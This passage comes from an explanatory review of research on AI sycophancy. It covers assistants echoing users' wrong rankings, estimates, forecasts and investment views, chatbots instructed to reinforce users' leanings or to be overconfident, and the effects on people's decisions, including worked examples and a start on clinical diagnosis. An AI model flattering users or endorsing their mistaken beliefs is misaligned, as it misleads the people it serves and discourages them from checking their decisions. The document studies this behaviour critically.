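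After two tasks, all participants watched a video about AI, including its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general techniques for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to limit sycophancy by leaving out their assumptions, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Compared with the general training, the sycophancy training cut by about three quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the participant had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). GPT-4o still recommended the wrong items, however, and carryover overall did not change significantly.

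Neither the training nor practice significantly changed final accuracy. The group taught about sycophancy had started with advice that followed their ordering of wrong items more closely, so some of the later drop may only be a return to a more typical level.

### Copying without a wish to please

Koyuturk and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-4o repeats a user's wrong item simply because the item is in the conversation. A language model generates each word according to its probability given the text so far, so mentioning a compass several times makes "compass" more probable in the reply. They do not report checking what GPT-4o would have recommended without the user's ranking. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), by contrast, counts a repeated error as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral question.

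Experiments on models alone support the idea that copying a user's mistake is part of a more general tendency. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree more when they had any context about the user. Shapira and colleagues gave models two different wrong answers, one from a user and one from a source described as reliable. When models changed their answer, they switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's, which is hard to explain as an effort to please the user.

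Shapira and colleagues also found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. If both behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, the process that lets an assistant use facts from a user can also lead it to copy the user's mistakes.

The remedy depends on why the copying happens. Asking the assistant to be more critical may do little if the wrong items are still in the conversation. That would fit the finding that training changed the positions but not the carryover.

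### Does the carryover cause the worse decisions?

Koyuturk and colleagues assigned the training at random, but not the initial rankings or the amount of carryover, so a hard scenario could explain part of the link between poor starts and poor advice. If a compass looks useful but the experts rank it low, the person and GPT-4o might each include it independently. The researchers accounted for the scenario when they analysed final accuracy, but they list only the initial score and the training group as predictors of advice quality.

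The link between carryover and final accuracy could also come from how strongly the person holds the misconception. Someone who is convinced that the compass matters will keep bringing it up, and GPT-4o may eventually include it. The same person will probably keep it in their final ranking whatever GPT-4o recommends. Carryover would then be high and final accuracy low, even if the advice had no effect on the decision.

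The evidence is better that a user's mistake can lead to a mistake by the assistant. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) summarises a test of five models with simulated students. Mentioning a wrong answer lowered a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by as much. The researchers chose which answer to mention, so question difficulty can't explain the change. The claim that copying the assistant's advice leads to a worse final ranking still rests on the correlation.

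The randomised design described earlier, in which the assistant learns only some people's views, would test that step. Koyuturk and colleagues also do not report whether people's final rankings were better on average than their initial ones. GPT-4o's advice may have improved most people's rankings even with the mistakes it copied.

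## What happens to a wrong estimate, forecast or investment plan?

Like the survival rankings, a numerical estimate can be partly right, so even wrong advice often improves it. This benefit shrinks as an assistant moves its advice closer to the user's figure. Psychologists have studied in some detail how people use numerical advice from other people. There is much less evidence on chatbots, and no experiment has yet randomised whether an assistant agrees with a wrong forecast or investment plan.

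### Why two wrong numbers can beat one

Suppose the freelance designer has to quote for a job that will take 100 hours. She estimates 140, and an assistant that doesn't know her figure estimates 80. If she averages the two, she gets 110, and her error falls from 40 hours to 10. The errors partly cancel because her estimate was too high and the assistant's was too low.

Advice of 120 would also have been off by 20, but it would have helped her much less. The average would be 130, which is off by 30, midway between the two errors. Minson and colleagues (2011) note that averaging helps much more when the two estimates "bracket" the right answer.

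Now suppose the assistant knows her figure and shifts its advice towards it.

| Advice | Distance moved towards her 140 | Error of the advice | Her final estimate | Her final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| 95 | 25% | 5 | 117.5 | 17.5 |
| 110 | 50% | 10 | 125 | 25 |
| 125 | 75% | 25 | 132.5 | 32.5 |
| 135 | 92% | 35 | 137.5 | 37.5 |
| 140 | 100% | 40 | 140 | 40 |

With advice of 135, she ends up only 2.5 hours closer to the truth than she started. In the second row, advice of 95 is more accurate than advice of 80 but leaves her with a larger error, because it offsets less of her own mistake. A developer who scored only the accuracy of the advice would think that a little sycophancy had improved the assistant.

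If w is the weight of advice and k is the fraction of the distance that the assistant moves towards the user's figure, then

final = initial + w(1 − k)(independent advice − initial)

So if an assistant moves its advice halfway towards the user's estimate, the effect is the same as if the user gave independent advice half as much weight. The formula also applies when the user starts closer to the truth than the assistant. If the designer had estimated 110 and the independent advice was 170, averaging the two would give her 140. An assistant that moved 90% of the way towards her estimate would advise 116, and averaging would give her 113.

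### How people weigh advice near and far from their own

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, showed them another student's estimate, and let them revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. In the first study, 30 students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised. The students' average error still fell about 20%, from 56.2 years to 44.8. A second study, with 48 students, found a similar drop, from 50.1 years to 40.2.

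In a third study, with 76 students, the "advice" was each student's own estimate with between 15 and 75 years added or subtracted. Half of the changes were towards the truth and half away from it, so the advice contained no information about the right date. None of the students noticed how Yaniv had made it, and they gave it average weights of 0.23 to 0.38, depending on how far it was from their estimate and how much they knew. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4. Of the three studies, this one most resembles using a sycophantic assistant, because the advice came from the student's own number. It also suggests that the gains in the other two studies came from the advice and not from a second attempt at the question. But the students and questions differed between studies, so this is not a randomised comparison.

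People who discount advice this much would benefit even less from it if the assistant shifted its figure towards theirs. The calculation assumes that the person and the assistant are equally accurate on average and make independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. With a weight of 0.27, independent advice reduces the typical error by about 22%, close to what Yaniv measured. The reduction falls to about 12% if the assistant moves halfway towards the person's figure, and to about 3% if it moves 90% of the way. People who gave both figures equal weight would lose less from a halfway shift, with the reduction falling from 29% to 21%.

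Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate, and that this effect was clearest among people who knew more. In the second study, the more knowledgeable students gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice a weight of 0.17. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, objected that grouping advice into three broad categories of distance could hide what happens when advice is very close. They had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that a computer had set 5% to 75% above or below each student's estimate. The students thought the advice came from a skilled earlier participant.

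The weight of advice was low when the advice was very close to a student's own estimate, rose steeply as the advice got further away, and then declined slowly. When the advice was closest, students kept their original estimate about 80% of the time. The further the advice was from their estimate, the more kilometres they moved, even though they discounted far advice. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, on the calories in food, and in a later study, *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*.

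Advice of 135 differs from the designer's own figure by less than 4%. She would probably keep 140 rather than average the two, so even the small improvement in the table may be too optimistic. Advice of 80 might seem implausible to her, and she might give it less than half the weight, but it would still change her estimate more than advice of 135 would.

### Near advice makes people surer

In Schultze and colleagues' first experiment, students who ignored advice close to their own estimate still became more confident in that estimate. The effect disappeared once the advice was about 35% to 40% away. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* also reports that when a good adviser largely agreed with people, their estimates and accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose significantly. Because people already tend to be overconfident, this can make their overconfidence worse.

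Some added confidence is reasonable if the adviser reached a similar number independently. But people also gain confidence when opinions are selected because they agree. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* had people estimate calories and then see three other people's estimates, either drawn at random or selected for being close to their own. People were more accurate with the random estimates but more confident with the selected ones.

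The selected estimates also agreed with each other, which could have explained the participants' confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt therefore added a group whose advisers agreed with each other but not with the participant. Confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's own estimate. Even a single assistant that repeats the designer's figure may therefore make her more confident in it.

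Agreement can also give an adviser more influence later. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which two advisers were equally accurate but one agreed with participants more often. When participants did not find out who had been right, that adviser influenced them more. Giving more weight to an adviser who agrees makes sense only if the adviser judges independently.

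People who are already confident may also benefit less from an AI's answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants recorded their confidence before seeing a model's answer. Seeing it improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points less for those with above-average confidence than for the others. They may have resisted good advice, as the paper suggests, or been right more often to begin with and so had less room to improve.

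### How far do models move towards the user's number?

The researchers in the MIT project that LaMontagne describes define numerical sycophancy as a model shifting its answer from the facts towards the user's belief, and verbal sycophancy as flattery and reassurance in the wording. Most of the evidence on numbers, though, comes from tests of anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even an arbitrary one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), for example, uses a classic question about African countries in the United Nations, with either 10 or 65 in the prompt, and compares the probabilities a model gives to different answers.

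*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases and found that longer deliberation did not reduce anchoring, the only bias on which the models generally erred in the same direction as people. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five test questions, but the average drop was only 0.015 on the study's bias score and just missed statistical significance.

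A model's confidence matters more than its accuracy in determining whether it resists an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a user's claim changes a model's answer only if its influence exceeds the lead that answer had over the alternative. Forecasts are therefore vulnerable, because a well-calibrated model should rarely be very confident about the future.

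*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a measure that would suit users' estimates well. A model answers the same question once with a high number in the prompt and once with a low one, and the anchoring index is

[ln(estimate after high) − ln(estimate after low)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

If the model answers 80 when shown 50 and 125 when shown 200, the index is 0.45/1.39, or about 0.32. An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to them. The experiment presents the same numbers as either the output of a random-number generator or figures from a reliable reference source. A good model would ignore the random numbers and use the reference figures. A third version, in which the number is the user's own guess, would measure numerical sycophancy directly.

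Without that version, the best evidence on the size of the shift is indirect. In Koyuturk and colleagues' survival tasks, GPT-4o's advice was 0.48 points worse for each point by which the person's own ranking was worse. If the same held for estimates, the assistant would move about halfway towards the designer's figure, and her final error would be about 24 hours instead of 10. The 95% interval around 0.48 is wide, giving final errors of about 14 to 35 hours. Some of the link may also come from tasks that were hard for both the person and GPT-4o, so the true shift could be smaller.

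An assistant can be right to move its estimate towards the user's, because the user may have information the model lacks. If the designer's estimate of 140 and the assistant's estimate of 80 were equally likely to be accurate, it would be sensible for the assistant to average them and advise 110. But if she took 110 for an independent opinion and averaged it with her own estimate, she would get 125, and her estimate would count for three quarters of the result. The assistant could avoid this by giving its own estimate separately, or by telling her that 110 already includes hers.

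### Forecasting with a deliberately bad assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a poor assistant harms people's forecasts. In November 2023, the 991 participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the rouble's exchange rate. Two groups had assistants running on GPT-4-Turbo. One assistant was told to follow the practices of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The other, which the researchers called noisy, was told to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

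The noisy assistant gave very inaccurate forecasts when the researchers asked it directly. Its figure for migrants was almost six times too high, while the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high. People who used the noisy assistant still forecast more accurately on average than the control group. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

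| Assistant | Average individual error | Same, without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast | Same, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Noisy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these results. Many people answered far too low, and some may have confused this figure with the price of a bitcoin. The noisy group's median answer was about 100,000 times the other groups' medians, which brought it closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant was significantly better than the noisy one, though both still beat the control. The researchers chose to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so that comparison needs repeating.

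Error cancellation may explain part of the noisy assistant's success. Its own forecasts were too high on all six questions, which would help anyone who started too low. But on the rouble question, its users had larger errors than the control group (0.78 against 0.67). Excluding the Bitcoin question, individual users of the noisy assistant did better than the control group on average, but their median forecast was worse (last column), probably because they all had the same biased adviser and shared errors don't cancel.

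The experiment shows that people can benefit from a bad assistant, but the noisy assistant was not instructed to agree with them. Its bias was the same for every user, so it could contradict someone who was badly wrong. A sycophantic assistant would not have helped a user who had mistaken the network's computing power for the price of a bitcoin.

Schoenegger and colleagues also did not record starting forecasts. People gave one forecast per question, with the assistant already open, so nobody can tell who started out wrong, how far they moved or whether the assistant had agreed with them. The study had no group without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that the assistants could in principle have made people's forecasts worse than if they had worked alone, though they think this unlikely.

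### What models recommend to investors

An investment plan often depends on a single estimate. Suppose the designer wants 500,000 in 30 years and expects her savings to grow by 9% a year, but the true figure will be 5%. She would save about 3,670 a year and end up with about 244,000. If an assistant independently suggests 5% and she averages the two, she plans on 7%, saves about 5,290 a year and ends up with about 352,000. If it suggests 8.5% instead, she plans on 8.75% and ends up with about 255,000. The independent advice still leaves her short of her goal, but by almost 100,000 less.

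Studies of AI financial advice have mostly examined what models recommend, not what investors then do. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. Each of their nine prompts described a person aged 15, 30 or 50 who was willing to take little, some or a lot of risk. They gave each prompt to each model ten times and compared the recommended portfolios with a low-cost fund that tracks shares worldwide.

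The models put more than 93% of the share investments into US companies, compared with 59% in the world fund. More than half of the money went into single shares or actively managed funds, and the portfolios had higher fees. The models also favoured shares that investors had recently traded heavily. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested later, had similar biases.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder and colleagues conclude that the models reinforce investors' biases. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the models' default advice has some of the same biases as human investors. Schmitt (2026), in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, reports a similar conclusion from a study by Stace Sirmans and colleagues. That study tested 48 models for 11 biases, according to LeCompte in *AIs Only Human?*. If an investor already favours US technology shares and the model recommends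 them to everyone, the agreement is coincidental rather than sycophantic. Winder and colleagues' prompts gave an age and an attitude to risk, but never a mistaken belief for the model to adopt.

Investors' stated attitude to risk did change the advice. Heavily traded shares made up as little as 0.67% of the portfolio for cautious investors, and as much as 38.18% for those willing to take many risks. An adviser should take more risk for a client who wants it, but could do so by holding more shares overall rather than favouring the currently popular ones. To test whether the models also adopt investors' mistakes, a researcher could keep the age and risk attitude fixed and add "I think US technology shares will keep beating everything else" to half of the prompts.

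Asking for better advice helped only partly. When "I don't want to pay any management fees" was added to the prompt, over 48% of the money still went into individual shares or active funds. A broader instruction to avoid common mistakes, such as a lack of diversification, worked better, but about 80% of the money still went into US assets.

The cost of following this advice is also unclear. Over the next 18 months, Copilot's portfolios earned significantly less for the risk they took than the world fund. ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did not differ significantly from the fund on this measure, which the researchers attribute to a strong period for technology shares. A concentrated portfolio can do well for years and still be a poor plan, so 18 months of returns can't show whether the advice was good.

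### The missing experiment

No investor saw the portfolios in *Biased echoes*, and Schoenegger and colleagues' assistants did not adapt their forecasts to the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose experiment includes financial and forecasting tasks, come closer to testing the effect of agreeing with a mistake, but they study how a chatbot moves people further in the direction they first leaned, whether or not they were wrong. The MIT researchers plan to vary numerical and verbal sycophancy separately and measure the effect on people's decisions, but LaMontagne's article reports no results.

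For forecasts, researchers could adapt the randomised design described earlier by moving the assistant's independent forecast none, half or nearly all of the way towards each person's first number. Once the outcomes were known, they could measure how much each level of agreement had worsened the final forecasts of people who started out wrong, and how much it had helped those who started closer to the truth than the assistant. Investment plans are harder to score because a bad plan can make money by chance. Researchers could avoid this problem by offering two funds that track the same index at different fees, so that the cheaper one is better whatever the market does, and randomising whether the assistant endorses the choice of people who pick the expensive one.

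## Does an ordinary chatbot push people further along their first leaning?

In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people with opposite first leanings ended up closer together, on average, after talking to an ordinary chatbot than they did without AI. Where a task had a right answer, the chatbot's users also came slightly nearer to it. Unlike the debugging, rule-finding and survival experiments, this one had a no-AI control, so it can show whether people would have done better without the chatbot. It is much less informative about people who start out wrong, because the researchers recorded which way people leaned but not whether that leaning was a mistake.

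### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The researchers recruited 1,510 US adults online in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30. In some tasks, people shared $3 with a stranger, split $1,000 between savings and a share fund, or said how much they would pay for coffee. Other tasks had a right answer, such as the total tax on an income of $50,000. Most decisions could affect a real payment, usually of a few dollars.

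For each task, people read a description, answered two comprehension questions and chose one of two leanings, such as sending the stranger "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, after talking to a baseline chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one. Everyone was assigned to each condition at least three times. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, also chosen at random.

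The researchers supplied an opening message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but only about 14% did. Participants then chatted for two and a half to four minutes, exchanging about nine messages in all, and made their final decision.

Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and reply in about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide."

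### How sycophantic was the chatbot?

Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that favour one side or the other in the 30 tasks. In a task where people chose how many paid counting jobs to do, for example, the pay favours doing more and the boredom favours doing fewer. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked which considerations the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

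A share above 50% doesn't prove sycophancy, because people may lean towards the side with more good arguments. The researchers compared what the chatbot told people who leaned opposite ways on the same task. The baseline chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the higher option, such as doing more jobs, with people who leaned towards it than with people who leaned against it. The difference was 58.7 points for the more sycophantic chatbot.

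Part of that difference could come from what people wrote during the chat. But in the baseline chatbot's first replies to the supplied opening messages alone, the difference was still 23.4 points. The two messages for each task contained the same facts but different leanings, so this difference counts as sycophancy under the test described earlier.

Four research assistants checked a sample of 160 conversations. They agreed with Claude on 79% of the considerations and with each other on 73%. But on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, they rated the baseline chatbot's agreement 5.8 on average, while Claude rated it 7.5. The baseline chatbot was slanted, but it still raised roughly two opposing considerations for every three supporting ones.

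### Did people move further apart?

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the difference between the average decisions of people who leaned up, towards the higher option, and people who leaned down. To combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, they divided each decision by the standard deviation of the control group's decisions in that task. They then estimated

choice = α + β₀ LeanUp + β₁ (T × LeanUp) + β₂ (T × LeanDown) + ε

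T is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for the control group. LeanUp is 1 for people who leaned up and 0 for the others, and LeanDown is the reverse. The constant α is the average decision of people who leaned down and had no AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

β₀ is the gap between the two groups without AI. β₁ is how far the chatbot moved people who leaned up, and β₂ is how far it moved people who leaned down. The chatbot's effect on polarisation is β₁ − β₂, which is positive if it drove the groups apart and negative if it brought them together. The intervals in the table follow from the reported standard errors.

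| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of people who leaned up (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Shift of people who leaned down (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| 95% interval for the change | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.10 to +0.04 |

Without AI, the groups finished 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap, while the more sycophantic one had no significant effect on it. Its interval rules out the gap widening by more than about 0.04 standard deviations, so the experiment was large enough to detect a substantial push.

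The results behind this average differed between the two models. With GPT-4o, the more sycophantic chatbot still narrowed the gap by 0.12 standard deviations. With GPT-5.2, it widened the gap by 0.05 standard deviations, which is not significantly different from zero. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 followed the extra instruction more closely.

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the task about the price of coffee showed even a marginally significant widening (p = 0.054), and one such result in 30 tasks could easily be chance. The effect did not differ significantly between types of task. For moral decisions, such as sharing money, the estimated narrowing was only 0.07 and could have been zero.

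### What researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts they recruited through mailing lists for economists, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly predicted that the baseline chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the two groups' decisions apart.

Most of the experts who predicted a narrowing thought, contrary to the data, that more sycophancy would bring people closer together, as it might if flattery put them off. Only six of the 249 predicted that the sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap but that its sycophancy would make the narrowing smaller.

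The question may have encouraged the majority's answer, since it told the experts to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic and did not mention that it might also be informative. Even so, the result needs replication because so many experts did not expect it, and Conlon and Schwardmann have so far published it only as a working paper.

### Why did the gap narrow?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people useful information, which outweighed its slant. Someone who leans towards sending money to a stranger has probably already thought of reasons to be generous, so a reminder that the money could get lost on the way may affect them more than another argument for generosity. Some validation may also make people more willing to listen to the other side.

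People may also expect a chatbot to be agreeable and discount its support, much as employers discount good grades when everyone gets them. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot had a different effect. Its users did not know it was more agreeable than usual, so they would have discounted its support by only the usual amount and treated the rest as real evidence.

The seven tasks with right answers give the best evidence that people learned something. People's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller with the baseline chatbot than without AI (95% interval 0.03 to 0.22). With the more sycophantic chatbot, errors were 0.10 standard deviations smaller in a simple comparison and 0.04 smaller after adjusting for differences between tasks and people. Of these last two results, only the simple comparison was statistically significant. The extra sycophancy probably made people less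 accurate, but this has not been established because the two chatbots did not differ significantly from each other.

Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the baseline chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, which they take as a sign that people found it informative. This is weaker evidence, because reassurance can evidently raise certainty without adding information. The more sycophantic chatbot gave people a more one-sided set of arguments, yet it raised certainty even more, and significantly so in tasks with no right answer.

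The researchers also consider whether people moderated their views because they disliked the flattery. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed it less. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is good evidence against dislike of flattery as the main explanation. Flattery also predicted people's decisions less well than the balance of supporting and opposing considerations did.

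Extra thinking time is harder to rule out as an explanation. The control group decided straight away, while the others chatted for about three minutes first. The researchers found that the narrowing was no greater in tasks where people deliberated for longer, and that it depended on what the chatbot told them. The more sycophantic chatbot took just as much time but did not bring people closer together. Still, three minutes of thought might make people more moderate whatever they read, and a chatbot's strong slant might cancel that effect. Time could also account for some of the gain in accuracy, and a control group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons would show how much.

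The chatbot might also have made people's choices more random. In a yes-or-no task, a person who leans towards yes can only stay there or switch to no, so random changes would narrow the gap. This probably inflated the main result. When the researchers replaced the answers to the three yes-or-no tasks with people's stated certainty, the narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations, though it remained significant. In the other 27 tasks, most people's choices were far from the ends of the scale, so random changes would have narrowed the gap less. Random changes also wouldn't have made people more accurate.

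Another possible explanation, which Conlon and Schwardmann do not test, is that the baseline chatbot may have tended to suggest middling options. In conversations printed in the paper, it suggested a contribution of 40–50% to someone who leaned towards putting little into a group fund, and it asked someone who leaned towards giving a contest's loser little whether they wanted to hedge with a moderate amount. This habit would bring the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together even if they learned nothing. It would also reduce errors in tasks where the right answer happened to lie near the middle of the scale.

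### Would other chatbots have the same effect?

To see whether their chatbots were typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks, with both leanings, to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, every model raised more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all of them were less sycophantic than the stronger version. The researchers also collected replies from ChatGPT itself and report that the baseline chatbot was similarly sycophantic.

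This comparison covers only a model's first reply, which it was told to keep to about two sentences. Assistants may give in to the user later in a conversation, since most of the failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' longer conversations came after the first reply. In about a quarter of the cases, Claude found no considerations on either side. The researchers scored these cases as perfectly balanced, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

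Since 2024, newer models have been only slightly more sycophantic than older ones, and the trend is not statistically significant. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that at this rate models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version they created by adding a single sentence to the instructions. This is not very reassuring, because a developer could make the same change immediately.

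Users' preferences may give developers little reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline one on a five-point scale. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a sycophantic model to a non-sycophantic one, but the results are compatible if people like some agreement and have little desire for more.

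The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, which suggests that the effect is not worse for frequent users. People who listed sycophancy as a drawback of AI were affected about as much as those who did not. The narrowing was about the same whether or not people had asked to discuss that particular task with the chatbot.

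The experiment did not include a candid assistant, so it can't show how much the baseline chatbot's sycophancy harmed people, but its two chatbots allow a rough estimate. When the share of supporting considerations rose from 62% to 77%, the narrowing shrank by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.012 for each percentage point. If the relationship is a straight line, a chatbot that raised equal numbers of considerations on both sides would narrow the gap by about 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the baseline chatbot. One that raised more than about 80% in support would widen it. Two chatbots are weak evidence for a straight line, but the researchers found a similar slope, 0.011, when they compared tasks in which the chatbots were more or less one-sided.

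### What if the first leaning is wrong?

Bringing opposite groups' estimates closer together doesn't necessarily make anyone more accurate. For example, people might be asked to estimate the total tax on $50,000, where the right answer is $10,500. In the invented figures below, the chatbot raises the estimates of people who lean low by $500 and lowers the estimates of people who lean high by $500.

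| | Leaned low: estimate | Leaned high: estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer between the groups, no AI | $8,000 | $14,000 | $3,000 |
| The same people with the chatbot | $8,500 | $13,500 | $2,500 |
| Both groups too high, no AI | $11,500 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| The same people with the chatbot | $12,000 | $17,000 | $4,000 |

The gap between the groups shrinks from $6,000 to $5,000 in both examples. When the right answer lies between the groups, everyone gets closer to it. When both groups are too high, the group further from the right answer gets closer to it, but the group that was nearly right moves away by the same amount. The measure of polarisation is the same in both cases. For the 23 tasks that the researchers did not class as objective, there is usually no agreed answer to show whether moving towards the middle was an improvement.

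Average error fell on the seven objective tasks, so the chatbot helped more than it hurt there, but the average doesn't show who benefited. People whose first leaning was wrong may have moved towards the right answer, or people whose first leaning was right may have become more precise while the others stayed where they were. The paper doesn't report errors separately for these two groups in either the main text or the appendix.

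The task descriptions contain enough information to work out which leanings were wrong. The right answers below are the author's calculations.

| Task | Right answer | Leaning in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a red marble came from the red bag | 43% | Probably the red bag |
| Tax on $50,000 (scale up to $40,000) | $10,500 | A larger share of earnings |
| Share of a budget to spend on milk rather than juice | 67% | More on juice |
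| Next year's earnings (scale $60,000 to $130,000) | $84,000 | Higher forecast |
| Remembered value of a company (scale up to $200) | $50 | Higher end |
| Lowest-value fish worth keeping (scale $0.10 to $10) | About $5.55 | Neither, clearly |
| Weight of a bucket of sand (scale 30 to 70 lb) | 60 lb | Neither, clearly |

In four of the five tasks where one leaning was clearly wrong, the people who leaned up were wrong. Across all seven objective tasks, the baseline chatbot moved people who leaned up by −0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.16 to 0.04) and people who leaned down by +0.12 (−0.01 to 0.24). The published figures therefore don't clearly show that the chatbot drew people away from a wrong leaning, but they don't rule it out, because both estimates are imprecise and mix different tasks.

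The researchers come closest to separating confused people from the rest by comparing cases according to answers on the comprehension questions. In 9.3% of cases, the person had made at least one mistake on these questions. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.36 standard deviations in those cases and by 0.19 in the others. We would expect this if the chatbot helped people who had misunderstood the task, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Someone can also answer both questions correctly and still lean the wrong way.

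The existing data could provide a better test. Each of the seven tasks has about 500 responses, split roughly equally among three conditions (no AI and each of the two chatbots). If half of the people leaned the wrong way, the five usable tasks would have about 420 responses from people who did in each condition. That is enough to detect a difference in errors of about 0.2 standard deviations between people with and without a chatbot, but an effect the size of the overall gain, 0.12, could easily be missed.

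A leaning is also much vaguer than the initial judgments in the earlier experiments. Suppose the designer did the tax task and repeated her mistake of applying the top rate the income reaches, 20%, to all of it. With the 5% state tax, she would get $12,500, which is $2,000 too high. On a scale that runs to $40,000, she might well choose "a smaller share of earnings", which is the right direction. The message supplied to the chatbot would then contain her correct leaning but not her mistake.

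The chatbot also had only the information people gave it. The opening messages printed in the paper leave out many of the figures, such as the pay for each counting job and the chance that a coin flip had decided the contest. To get a calculation, people had to type in the missing numbers during a chat of at most four minutes. A chatbot with the full tax schedule might have corrected more errors, but if it had also received the designer's figure, it would have had a specific wrong answer to endorse.

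In the model described earlier, all the net harm from sycophancy comes from discouraging people from checking. The setting also left little room for that harm, because people made their decision right after the chat and had no accountant to consult. The more sycophantic chatbot made people slightly more confident, by about 0.06 standard deviations, that the best decision lay in the direction they had first leaned, but their decisions did not change significantly. With days to decide, someone who felt more confident might have stopped looking for a second opinion.

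These limits help explain why the results don't contradict Batista and Griffiths, who compared an unmodified chatbot with random examples rather than with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake, and they point to work by Cheng and colleagues on conflicts between people.

The researchers could test sycophantic confirmation directly by using the earlier randomised design with the objective tasks. They would ask people for an estimate instead of a leaning and give the chatbot all the figures it needs.

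## Do clinicians keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI agrees?

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants decided straight after the chat, so they had little chance to check anything further. Clinicians can usually look again, order a test or ask a colleague, but these checks may seem unnecessary if an AI agrees with a wrong diagnosis.

The evidence comes mainly from diagnostic tools that never receive the clinician's opinion, so when they agree with a wrong judgment, it is by coincidence rather than sycophancy. Clinicians should respond similarly to either kind of agreement, because they see only that the AI agrees. In the studies below, clinicians rarely revised a wrong judgment that the AI shared, but none shows that they would have revised it more often without the AI.

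### Ending the search too early

Premature closure is the habit of no longer looking for other diagnoses once one seems well supported. Suppose a patient has chest pain after a heavy meal, and the doctor suspects heartburn. An AI that reads the same notes also suggests heartburn. If the doctor then skips the electrocardiogram she would otherwise have ordered, she may miss a heart attack.

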